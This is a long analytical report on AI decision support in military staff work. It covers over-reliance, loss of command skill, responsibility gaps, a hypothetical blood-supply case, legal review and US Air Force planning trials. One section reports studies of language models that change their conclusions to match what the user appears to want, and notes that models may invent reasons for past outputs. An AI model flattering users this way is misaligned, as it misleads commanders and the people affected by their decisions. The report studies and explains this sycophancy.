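People may therefore be more careful with AI when someone's life is obviously at stake. If so, experiments on targeting will underestimate over-reliance in supply, intelligence and personnel work. Testing this conjecture would require giving the same soldiers wrong advice on both kinds of task.

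### Officers and language models

Studies of officers who use language models have so far shown more about the software than about the officers' judgement. An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College tested the models on mission analysis, a planning task that does not itself involve force (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The models sped up text-heavy work and helped where the staff lacked expertise. People still had to check whether the output was realistic, correct the graphics and make the final judgement.

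The US Army War College tried out Donovan, a generative AI system, in a week-long classified war game in May 2025. The college's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that the players found it could not calculate or reason about geography as well as planning requires. The contract also made it hard for the vendor to fix such problems. A newer product may well pass calculations to ordinary software, so the problem with calculation may be gone.

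These results show why an officer needs a separate level of trust for each task. Suppose a major uses a chatbot for a month to summarise reports, finds it excellent, and then asks it how much fuel a road march will take. The chatbot answers in the same confident prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts inappropriate delegation as over-reliance, along with accepting wrong output. By that definition, the major over-relies on the chatbot by asking the question, even if the answer is right.

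Under-use is likely in some office work too. A January 2026 opinion piece in Small Wars Journal predicts that some soldiers would rather have no feedback on their performance than feedback from an AI, even if it were correct, because they would take AI feedback as a sign that their commander did not consider them worth the time. This preference can be reasonable, since a soldier may want to know what her commander thinks of her, and she can't learn that from a machine's assessment, however accurate.

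### Why a well-trained sergeant still follows the machine

Suppose the sergeant in charge of the brigade's workshop understands the maintenance program perfectly and knows that nearly three in four of its alerts are false. The brigade moves tomorrow, and her four mechanics have ten hours each, enough to inspect only 20 of the 67 flagged vehicles. Inspecting the other 47 would take 94 more hours of work, and more training would not fix that shortage.

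She has to release the remaining 47 vehicles or hold them back. If she releases one and it blocks a mountain road, the log will show that she overrode the software. If she holds back a sound truck, hardly anyone will ask about it. Her commander has announced that the brigade will follow the program, and the other workshops have held back every flagged vehicle. She will probably do the same, even though she knows exactly how reliable the alerts are. That would be relying on them too much, because about 34 of the 47 vehicles are sound and the brigade would leave short of trucks.

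If the brigade instead ranked its workshops by the number of vehicles they released, she might make the opposite error and release all 47, of which about 13 would break down.

The evidence for these pressures is uneven. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites repeated findings that people judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act with the same outcome. Overriding a recommendation looks like an action, while letting it stand can look like doing nothing. This fits the argument by Amoroso and colleagues that an officer who wrongly overrides the AI takes the blame herself, though the findings don't establish whether she would be legally liable.

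Lushenko argues that leaders set the norms for adopting AI and that people base their trust partly on how others treat the machine. Both claims are plausible in an army, but his survey didn't test them.

An organisation can also build over-reliance into its procedures. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the Patriot, an American air defence missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that if the rules tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, harm can follow even when the operator is not biased. In that case, the people who write the rules have to correct the problem.

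CSET also warns that organisations may give a decision too little time or too few people because their leaders overestimate what the AI can do. If a headquarters halves its planning staff because software drafts plans faster, half as many people are left to find errors in those plans.

### Loss of skill and the argument about command judgement

A maintenance sergeant who has listened to gearboxes for fifteen years can use that experience to judge an AI program's alerts. A mechanic who joins after the program arrives may only ever inspect flagged vehicles, and would then learn little about the faults the program misses. Bainbridge worried mostly that automation would leave skilled people out of practice, but with AI, beginners may never acquire the skill.

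Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, extend the worry to generals. They start with *coup d'œil*, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Talent plays a part, but officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeatedly making their own decisions. They argue that a commander who accepts the software's recommendation in every planning cycle stops getting that practice. They add that armies using similar models will lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognise a surprise, and that commanders will act on political choices built into the software without seeing them.

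A June article by the CIA (2026) makes a related argument about intelligence analysts. Better sensors and faster computers gave analysts more data, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can also propose the hypotheses and write the narrative, the work in which analysts exercise their judgement.

There is good reason to believe part of the argument that AI is making officers worse commanders. People need practice to gain and keep skills, and *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. The conclusion about officers is still conjecture, though. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a conceptual argument and do not compare officers who command with AI to those who command without it.

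They also cite research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the advice was demonstrably wrong, compared with 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians in the aircraft experiment. Acceptance varies widely with the task and the set-up, so nobody should assume the higher figure applies to a headquarters without measuring it there.

AI could also give officers more practice. A staff college that uses software to play the enemy might run twenty planning exercises a year instead of two. Students would benefit if they made their own plans before looking at the software's, but probably much less if they edited its draft. A fair test would be to train one group of officers with AI for a year and another without it, then have both plan one operation without software and another with software that makes mistakes.

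Few people would worry if logistics officers forgot how to do long division, but a skill is worth preserving if the unit may have to work without the software, or if people need the skill to notice that the software is wrong. Command judgement meets both conditions, so the conjecture is worth testing even though the evidence is thin.

### Models that agree with the commander

Language models create a further problem for calibrated trust, because their answers can depend on what the user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of fourteen leading models on artificial data with known answers. The models most likely to answer a neutral question correctly were often among the most likely to change their conclusion when the question favoured a particular answer. The tests concerned data analysis rather than military planning, and newer models may behave differently.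 Still, a buyer who chooses the model with the best scores on ordinary benchmarks may get one that readily changes its conclusions to suit the user.

Suppose a staff wants to know which bridges can carry loaded fuel trucks, and half of them can. When the question is neutral, a model answers "yes" for 90% of the strong bridges and 10% of the weak ones, so a "yes" is right 90% of the time. Then a captain writes that the general wants to use a certain bridge and asks the model to confirm that the bridge will hold. Suppose the model answers "yes" to questions like this for 95% of the strong bridges and 60% of the weak ones. A "yes" is then right only about 61% of the time. If the staff tested the model with neutral questions, it will rely on these answers far too much.

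The problem gets worse when several officers consult the model. The logistics, engineering and intelligence officers have all heard which bridge the general prefers, and each mentions it to the model. The general then receives three reports in favour, which look like separate opinions although her preference influenced all of them. Officers without AI also tell generals what they want to hear, but an engineer who doubts the bridge knows that she is keeping quiet, and may speak up if someone asks her directly. If she has let the model do the analysis, she may never have developed that doubt.

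Fluent answers make this harder to notice, and familiarity may too. The January piece in Small Wars Journal quotes Major General Hank Taylor of the US Army: "Chat and I are really close lately". A commander who feels close to a chatbot has more reason than most to check whether its answers ever contradict his views, though the remark doesn't show that Taylor took bad advice.

A staff can test whether a model just agrees with its users by having one officer ask it to confirm that a bridge will hold and another, in a separate session, ask it to confirm that the same bridge will collapse. If the model confirms both, the staff has learned nothing about the bridge and needs to send an engineer.

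## Who is responsible for a decision that AI has shaped

Suppose nobody sends the engineer, the general orders the fuel trucks across, and the bridge collapses, killing two drivers. The question of who was responsible could mean four different things.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Legal liability is about whom a court can punish or order to pay, and it doesn't always require blame, since an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. Under command responsibility in international criminal law, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. Armies usually use the term more broadly. US Army regulations, for example, make commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. The duty to account is the duty to explain what one knew, what one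 decided and why. A person can owe this explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

The general committed no war crime, but under the broad sense of command responsibility she must answer for the collapse and explain her order. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether she should have known that the model tends to agree with whoever asks. Anyone who claims that AI removes responsibility therefore has to specify whether they mean criminal guilt, the duty to answer for the outcome, or blame.

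### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He started from ordinary products, whose manuals describe how they will behave. A person who uses such a product as described controls it and is therefore responsible for the result. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

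A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme, because no manual can describe everything it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

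Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Together the two give this chain of reasoning:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
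4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is.

Sparrow defends the fourth step by arguing that holding someone responsible means treating her as a proper target of punishment. Punishment has to make its target suffer, and damaging a machine doesn't do that. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible themselves. He adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies deserve that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

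Both writers allow for ordinary accidents. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars rover by signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow objects only to ways of fighting that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, so a single death for which nobody is responsible doesn't show that his objection applies to a technology.

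### When the machine only advises

Sparrow thought a version of the problem would remain even if people made the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft if the icon was wrong. He doesn't answer, but he insists that someone must be responsible for the decisions the pilot relied on.

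The first premise is too strict, because people are often responsible even when they didn't know something they should have known. A driver who never has her brakes checked can't excuse a crash by saying she didn't know they were worn. The tracing condition likewise depends on what a person was in a position to understand.

The second premise is true of many AI systems, but it doesn't support the third as well as it seems to. An officer may be unable to predict a program's next answer and still know how often its answers are wrong. Sparrow himself accepts that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that miss, because she took that risk knowingly. She can also knowingly risk a bad forecast if someone has tested the program in similar conditions and it has not changed since.

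AI advice threatens responsibility in a different way than an autonomous weapon does. The commander still decides, but the AI supplies the facts, and her decision means little if those facts are wrong and she cannot check them.

Matthias considered having an expert check every answer from a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, but he dismissed the idea because hospitals would use the program where they had no expert. Armies have a similar problem, since they buy software to read reports that their staff have no time to read. But an expert who can't check every answer can still check a sample, or the answers where a mistake would do the most harm. A commander would then know enough to be responsible for relying on the program.

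The fourth premise holds for advice too, because software can't deserve blame. But without the third premise, it doesn't follow that nobody deserves blame. The responsible person will often be someone who decided how to use the software rather than the officer who approved its output. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The second claim is plausible for blame, since some harms are nobody's fault, but less plausible for the duty to account. The drivers' families may accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know why the trucks were on the bridge.

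### Accepting responsibility in advance

Armies can reply to Sparrow that the commander is responsible for choosing to rely on the machine. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can solve the problem. Sparrow objects that this punishes officers for things they couldn't control. The objection is weaker when the machine gives advice, because an officer can usually ignore it. It is stronger again if her superiors ordered her to use the software and gave her no time to question it, but then those superiors should be held responsible for the order.

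Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would work well for compensation and the duty to account, because families would know whom to ask. It works less well for blame. A general can promise to explain a program's failures and to resign over them, but signing for the program doesn't make her guilty of a fault she couldn't prevent. The arrangement could also protect a careless developer if investigators stop looking once they find the general's name.

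### Blood for the wrong hospital

A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility among several people. A division has two field hospitals, East and West, and 100 units of blood for the next day. An AI program forecasts casualties and recommends sending 80 units to East and 20 to West. At 04:00 a logistics officer has ten minutes to review the split before the trucks leave, and he approves it.

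By noon East has needed 30 units of blood and West 50. The division has enough for everyone, but 50 spare units are at East, five hours away by the only safe road. West runs out, and four patients die whom the surgeons would probably have saved.

The fighting had moved west during the night, and enemy jamming had cut off the casualty reports from there. The program counted each missing report as zero casualties.

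| Person | Knew | Did not know | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the program treats missing reports, which she explained on page 40 of the manual | That the western reports had stopped | Made the screen show a warning when reports were missing |
| Data officer | The western reports stopped at midnight | How the program treats missing reports | Told the logistics officer |
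| Tester | She had tested only days with complete reports, and said so in her findings | How the program would behave on other days | Refused to approve the program without further tests |
| Logistics officer | The recommended split, and that 95% of test forecasts were within ten units | That any reports were missing | Questioned the split, if he had a reason to |
| Commander | The tester's findings, including the missing tests | That the western reports had stopped | Kept a reserve of blood |

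No one knew both that the reports had stopped and how the program would respond, but several people knew enough to have prevented these deaths. If responsibility required full knowledge of the facts, as the first premise says, nobody would be responsible for them.

The commander probably deserves the most blame. A month earlier she had abolished a reserve of 30 units at a depot an hour from both hospitals, because the forecasts were so accurate. She knew that nobody had tested them with missing reports, and reports often go missing in war. With the reserve, the trucks would have taken 56 units to East and 14 to West, and the depot could have sent West another 30. West would have been 6 units short instead of 30.

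Sparrow says that manufacturers who disclose a machine's limits pass responsibility to those who use it anyway. That seems too generous to the developer here. She could foresee that reports would sometimes be missing and could easily have added an on-screen warning, so a sentence on page 40 is only a weak defence.

If the data officer's orders told him to report interruptions, he failed to do so, but if they didn't, more of the fault lies with whoever wrote them. The tester was honest about the limits of her work, and she got only three days for it after asking for two weeks. The official who cut her time isn't in the table, and investigators who start with the people who handled the forecast that night might never hear of him.

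The logistics officer deserves little blame, since his screen showed him nothing unusual. He still owes the inquiry an account of what he saw and why he approved it.

Suppose instead that the screen warns of missing reports, the tester gets her two weeks and the commander keeps the reserve, but the enemy sends false reports that nobody could reasonably have detected. If patients still die, nobody on the division's side is at fault. The deaths are like others caused by enemy deception, and the use of AI doesn't create a special gap in responsibility.

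### The person nearest the screen

The logistics officer is the easiest of the five to blame, because his name is on the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame falls on someone who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

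Blaming the wrong person is unfair, and it also leaves the cause in place. If the division replaces the logistics officer and changes nothing else, the program will make the same mistake the next time the enemy jams the reports.

The philosopher Kate Devitt, in her chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the year before, so the operator had nobody to help her watch for hazards or keep her alert. She took the wheel two-hundredths of a second before the impact. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

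Devitt argues that the job demanded attention that people can't reliably sustain, as researchers have known since they studied British naval radar operators in the 1940s. But she also notes that the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road instead of her phone. The operator bore some responsibility, and the injustice was that the people who designed her job faced no comparable consequences. The logistics officer has a stronger case against being blamed, because paying closer attention to his screen would not have revealed the missing reports.

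People can also blame the machine too readily. Devitt cites Johnson (2023), who argues that human-like interfaces make users feel less responsible and let them use the AI as a scapegoat. A commander who gives up her reserve and then says the forecast was wrong is blaming the AI in this way.

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that people and AI systems come to share human agency, the capacity to make choices and act, when they work together. She therefore questions the idea that a human simply uses a tool. This "distributed agency" ranges from cases where people keep most of their discretion to cases where the machine's output largely determines the decision. A headquarters contains many such relationships at once, including some between programs, and small shifts towards the machines can add up. Bode recommends that armed forces map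 these relationships and decide where a shift is acceptable. For example, it may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets.

For the division, such a map would probably have shown that the forecast determined the split on most nights and that the officer's approval rarely changed it. That would be good evidence of the program's influence, but it would not make the program partly to blame. Bode traces the machine's part back to people, because developers build their own choices and values into it. In this case, somebody designed the program to treat silence as a sign of safety. She also warns that the person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

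### What the law covers

The legal review that Klonowska would extend from new weapons to targeting software probably doesn't reach the blood program. The rule behind it, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group named itself, covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, find no global consensus on whether it includes decision-support systems. They set out four questions that Klonowska would use to decide:

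- Could the system make it harder for a state to obey the law of war?
- Is it integral to military decision-making?
- Does it produce intelligence that a commander can act on, rather than just present information?
- Can it contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm on the battlefield, and is that its purpose?

The blood program arguably passes the first three tests. The Geneva Conventions require armies to care for the wounded on both sides, and only urgent medical reasons justify treating one patient first. A program that learned to send less blood to hospitals with many enemy prisoners could lead an army to break that rule. But the program fails the fourth test because it has no offensive purpose. Klonowska designed her questions to identify software that contributes to attacks, and they would probably miss software that leads an army to break the law by withholding care.

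Trabucco and Larsen reply to Klonowska that procurement already involves extensive testing, which can address many of her concerns. They also suggest a legal review designed for AI outside weapons. That review would suit the blood program better, because an accuracy test may not show which patients the errors affect. The tester also lost most of her two weeks during procurement. Lawyers writing in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* want reviews of AI-enabled weapons to continue after purchase, since a system may behave differently in new surroundings. The same reasoning applies to a forecast that a division takes from a quiet front to one where signals are jammed.

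Some legal duties apply to planning itself. Besides precautions before an attack, the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. Other rules protect relief supplies and the wounded. All these duties still apply when a staff follows software. In targeting, the legal standard for commanders is what was reasonable given the information available to them. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet that standard. The commander who read that nobody had tested the forecasts with missing reports would find it hard to plead ignorance under the same standard.

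The deaths at West would probably not be a war crime, because nobody meant to deprive the patients of blood. Command responsibility in the narrow sense wouldn't apply either, since no subordinate committed a crime. That leaves military discipline and domestic law. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which might cover the data officer if he ignored an order to report interruptions.

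Compensation depends heavily on the country. Since a 1950 Supreme Court decision, American service members generally can't sue their government for injuries that arise from their service. Manufacturers also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The developer's page 40 might help her more in an American court than it does morally. British law is somewhat more open to claims. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue negligence claims over equipment and training. A British family could therefore have a chance of compensation for a mistake that would lead only to a disciplinary hearing in the United States.

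### When headquarters can see every truck

So far the division has made its own decisions about blood, but a higher headquarters that can see the same forecast may start making them instead. This would go against mission command, which leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve their superiors' aim. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the doctrine to 19th-century Prussian reforms, when armies had begun to move too fast, and over too great a distance, for one commander to direct everything.

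AI weakens one of the original reasons for delegating, because it can give a distant general a detailed picture of the whole battlefield. The article warns that this may tempt her to manage every tactical action herself, and cites a French Army finding that some centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". In *Transcending weapon systems*, Klaus worries that soldiers who receive detailed orders on a screen may follow them without question, even when they know something that should change the plan. A nurse at West might hear the fighting come closer but would have no reason to report it if she believed headquarters could already see it.

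Centralisation also has advantages. A corps that sees the stocks of twenty hospitals can move blood to where it will save the most people, while hospitals that manage their own stocks may hoard. But AI can help subordinates too. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes small systems that would run at the front without a link to headquarters, and supply software that reallocates stocks as front-line needs change. It predicts that Western armies will use AI to empower subordinates because they have a long tradition of delegation. However, the article offers no comparison of units with and without such tools to support this prediction, and the French example suggests the opposite.

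When a decision moves to someone else, responsibility for it should move too, but it may not. Suppose a corps headquarters changes a setting so that the program favours East when dividing the blood supply, because the corps plans an offensive there. The division's logistics officer still approves the split each morning, so formally nothing has changed. If West runs out of blood, an inquiry that looks only at approvals will blame the division for a choice the corps made. Silence can also leave responsibility unclear, because a division commander who knows that the corps is watching may take its silence as consent, while the corps assumes that she is in charge.

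Better information may also expose senior commanders to more blame. A general who could see on her screen that the western reports had stopped will find it harder to argue that she couldn't have known. But she can't watch every feed for every unit, so having access to information shouldn't count as knowing it. A corps could avoid much of this confusion by stating which decisions it has taken over and when it hands them back.

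### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the deaths at West would need more than the logistics officer's approval. At a minimum, it would need:

- the exact version of the program that ran that night, its settings, and who had changed them;
- the data it received, including the gaps and the time each report arrived;
- what the logistics officer's screen showed, how long he had, and what he did;
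- the manual, the test findings, and a list of who received them;
- the orders that cut the testing time, abolished the reserve and set the data officer's duties;
- the forecasts from other nights, with any changes that officers made and what happened afterwards.

Investigators need the program itself so they can test it, because inspecting it often doesn't reveal the cause of an error. Matthias points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to infer this from its behaviour. With the original version and data, investigators could run the forecast again, add the missing western reports and see whether the split changes. Asking a language model to explain an old recommendation is a poor substitute, because it may invent its reasons.

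The data need the same care. If the western reports arrive at 09:00 but the database files them under 04:00, when they were written, the logistics officer will seem to have ignored information that he never received.

Some vendors already offer records of this kind. According to Devitt, Palantir says that its defence platform keeps a "secure digital record of operations" as people and AI act on it. She objects that the public material doesn't explain how users can check the language model's output. A log of operations may also cover the officer's ten minutes in detail but omit the three days of testing, because the decision about testing was made months earlier in another office. Investigators who rely on the log alone could therefore blame the officer, with more evidence against him than they would have had without it.

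Officers who expect every click in a detailed record to count against them may follow the software more often to protect themselves. The inquiry can use the forecasts from other nights to check for this. If officers had to justify changing a split but never had to justify approving one, that may help explain why the logistics officer asked no questions.

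## Operational planning when AI writes the options

Planning software can give a staff hundreds of courses of action, each with its own aircraft, routes and timings, whereas the logistics officer in the blood case had one recommendation to approve or change. Someone on the staff has to choose one and be able to explain the choice. The US Air Force has tested such software in Las Vegas since April 2025, which makes planning one of the best-documented uses of AI in military staff work.

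### How software drafts, simulates and ranks a plan

Suppose missiles damage the runway at an air base while its twelve refuelling tankers are in the air. Four other airfields are within range. If each tanker can go to any of the four, there are 4^12, or nearly 17 million, ways to distribute them. A staff with half an hour will consider three or four of these. A search program can discard every plan that breaks a rule, such as one that sends an airfield more aircraft than it can park, and keep thousands of others.

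A language model instead drafts plans from a description. *COA-GPT*, summarised in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes the mission as text or an image, gives the model military doctrine to work from, and returns courses of action within seconds. Such a plan can read well but be unworkable, for example by putting eight tankers on an airfield with room for five. Some researchers therefore want the model to propose plans and other programs to check them. One paper that argues for this is *LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks*, cited in *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning by language models.

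The software can then simulate each plan, although it predicts fuel use far better than the enemy's next move. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes proposals for AI war-gaming platforms that would help staffs evaluate their options, and the Air Force wants AI to explore courses of action for both sides. Yet Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, told an audience that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026). Simulations will therefore tend to overstate the chances of a plan that works only if all twelve crews receive their new orders.

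A simple program ranks the plans by scoring each one on criteria such as speed and safety, multiplying each score by a weight, and adding up the results. Factors it doesn't score have no effect on the ranking.

### How a staff can lose control of the plan

Moving the tankers may also require a Navy ship to defend the new airfield, a satellite to watch the approaches and a cyber unit to protect the fuel system. Armed forces call this a multi-domain operation. *From Exploitation to Augmentation* (Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt, 2024) defines the term as the coordination of military activities at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Few officers know all five domains well, so a staff has the most to gain from software when planning these operations.

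Van den Bosch and Roelofs, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, link the loss of human control in multi-domain planning to unsuitable training data, poor understanding and tunnel vision. All three could affect the plan for the tankers. The software may have been trained on peacetime flights, when no airfield came under attack. The staff may not understand why it ranks one airfield above another. Once officers have a ranked list of plans, they may compare only those and stop looking for others, such as refuelling the tankers in the air to buy time.

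These problems reinforce each other. An air officer who knows little about ships can't tell that the data on the Navy's defences are out of date, and without a plan of her own she has nothing to compare the list with. In terms of the six dimensions of control, she may have enough time and full power to reject a plan, but not understand enough to use them.

### Three trials in 2025

The Air Force trials are based on the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), company and Air Force programmers spend about two weeks building tools for one of these decisions, and military operators try them in a simulation. Most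 of the published results come from the organisers.

The first DASH, in April 2025, focused on working out which actions are possible and permissible in response to something on the battlefield. Tasks ranged from striking an enemy to refuelling friendly planes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Four company teams and one military team built tools for American and Canadian air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft during an operation. The battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them.

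Henley (2025) reports in the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that average decision time fell "seven-fold". The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the tools in the second round.

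Six company teams and one military team took part in DASH 2 in July. They had to choose the best available weapon for a target, which is a targeting task, but the quantity of output would be a problem in any kind of planning. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and describes the software as equal to people in accuracy. In one case about 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the organisers say that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

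Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the trial, was more cautious. He said that the AI had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that some of the AI's weren't "completely viable" (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). The errors were subtle, and his example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He said two weeks had been too short to build in all the necessary checks.

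The reported gains in speed differ widely. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold one by counting options per second. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said recommendations arrived "sixteen-fold faster" (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025)). The 400-fold figure is the least useful, because a commander who needs one plan doesn't benefit from nine more unless somebody reads them.

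DASH 3, in September, came closest to testing the planning of a whole operation. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Besides an airstrike, the problems included rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, gathering intelligence on an unexplained electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The software produced options in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the "best in machine-class" solutions reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48% for the options people produced.

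The "best in class" figure compares the best software, rather than the average tool, with the human participants in general. If one tool scored 97% and five others scored 70%, the average would be 74.5%. The official article doesn't give the number of operators or plans behind the percentages.

In a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explained why people had done so badly. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. But the company with the 97% score had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the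 written guidance for its software, so some of the credit for that score belongs to the people who prepared the data.

People at war are also tired and face unfamiliar problems, so the stress doesn't make the comparison unfair. The clean data are a bigger problem, because nobody will tidy the spreadsheets during an attack. The result is good evidence that software can outperform people on new problems when someone has prepared the information well, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a headquarters that receives late and contradictory reports.

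The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a faulty plan in DASH 2 involved bad weather, so the 97% doesn't show that developers had solved that problem. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan.

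### Linking the tools together in 2026

The next trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH) in May 2026, combined the three functions from the earlier trials in one workflow to test what happens when one tool's output becomes another's input. Six company teams and a military team built the tools, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel joined the Air Force operators. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported in July that the analysis was still under way, though Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions.

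The most concrete result is an estimate from one captain, Adam Sochia. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. During that week, his team had also had time to practise, and the programmers had adapted the software in response to operators' comments.

Linking tools can also compound their errors. Suppose each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and nobody corrects a mistake. Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the final plans will be free of error. With 97% accuracy at every step, three steps would give 91%, but all 13 steps of battle management would give only 67%. These figures show why a staff can't judge a chain of tools by the accuracy of each tool alone. They are not forecasts, because real errors are rarely independent and operators will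 catch some of them.

The latest trial took place in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios that included logistics and mid-simulation changes to the rules of engagement. Software compared the runs with and without the tools in real time, but the article gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, because experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is valid.

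### Three hundred options for each problem

During DASH 2, one company's tool produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the options for one problem and 100 hours to read them all. A headquarters would therefore need 100 reviewers working without a break to keep up with the tool. A minute is also very little time to notice an error such as an airfield having the wrong type of fuel.

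The table shows how many of 300 options would be unsound at two of the reported validity rates. It is only an illustration, since it combines different trials. The 70% rate comes from one company's tool in DASH 2, which may not have been one of the two tools that produced 6,000 solutions. The 97% rate comes from the best tool in DASH 3, which had a different task.

| | 70% valid | 97% valid |
|---|---|---|
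| Unsound options among 300 | 90 | 9 |
| Chance that one option picked at random is unsound | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that ten options picked at random are all sound | 3% | 73% |

A defender of the software could reply that nobody needs to read all 300 plans. Many will be near-copies that differ only in which tanker lands where. If an airfield closes, one check removes every plan that uses it. The commander needs only one good plan, and the ranking lets her staff start with the most promising ones.

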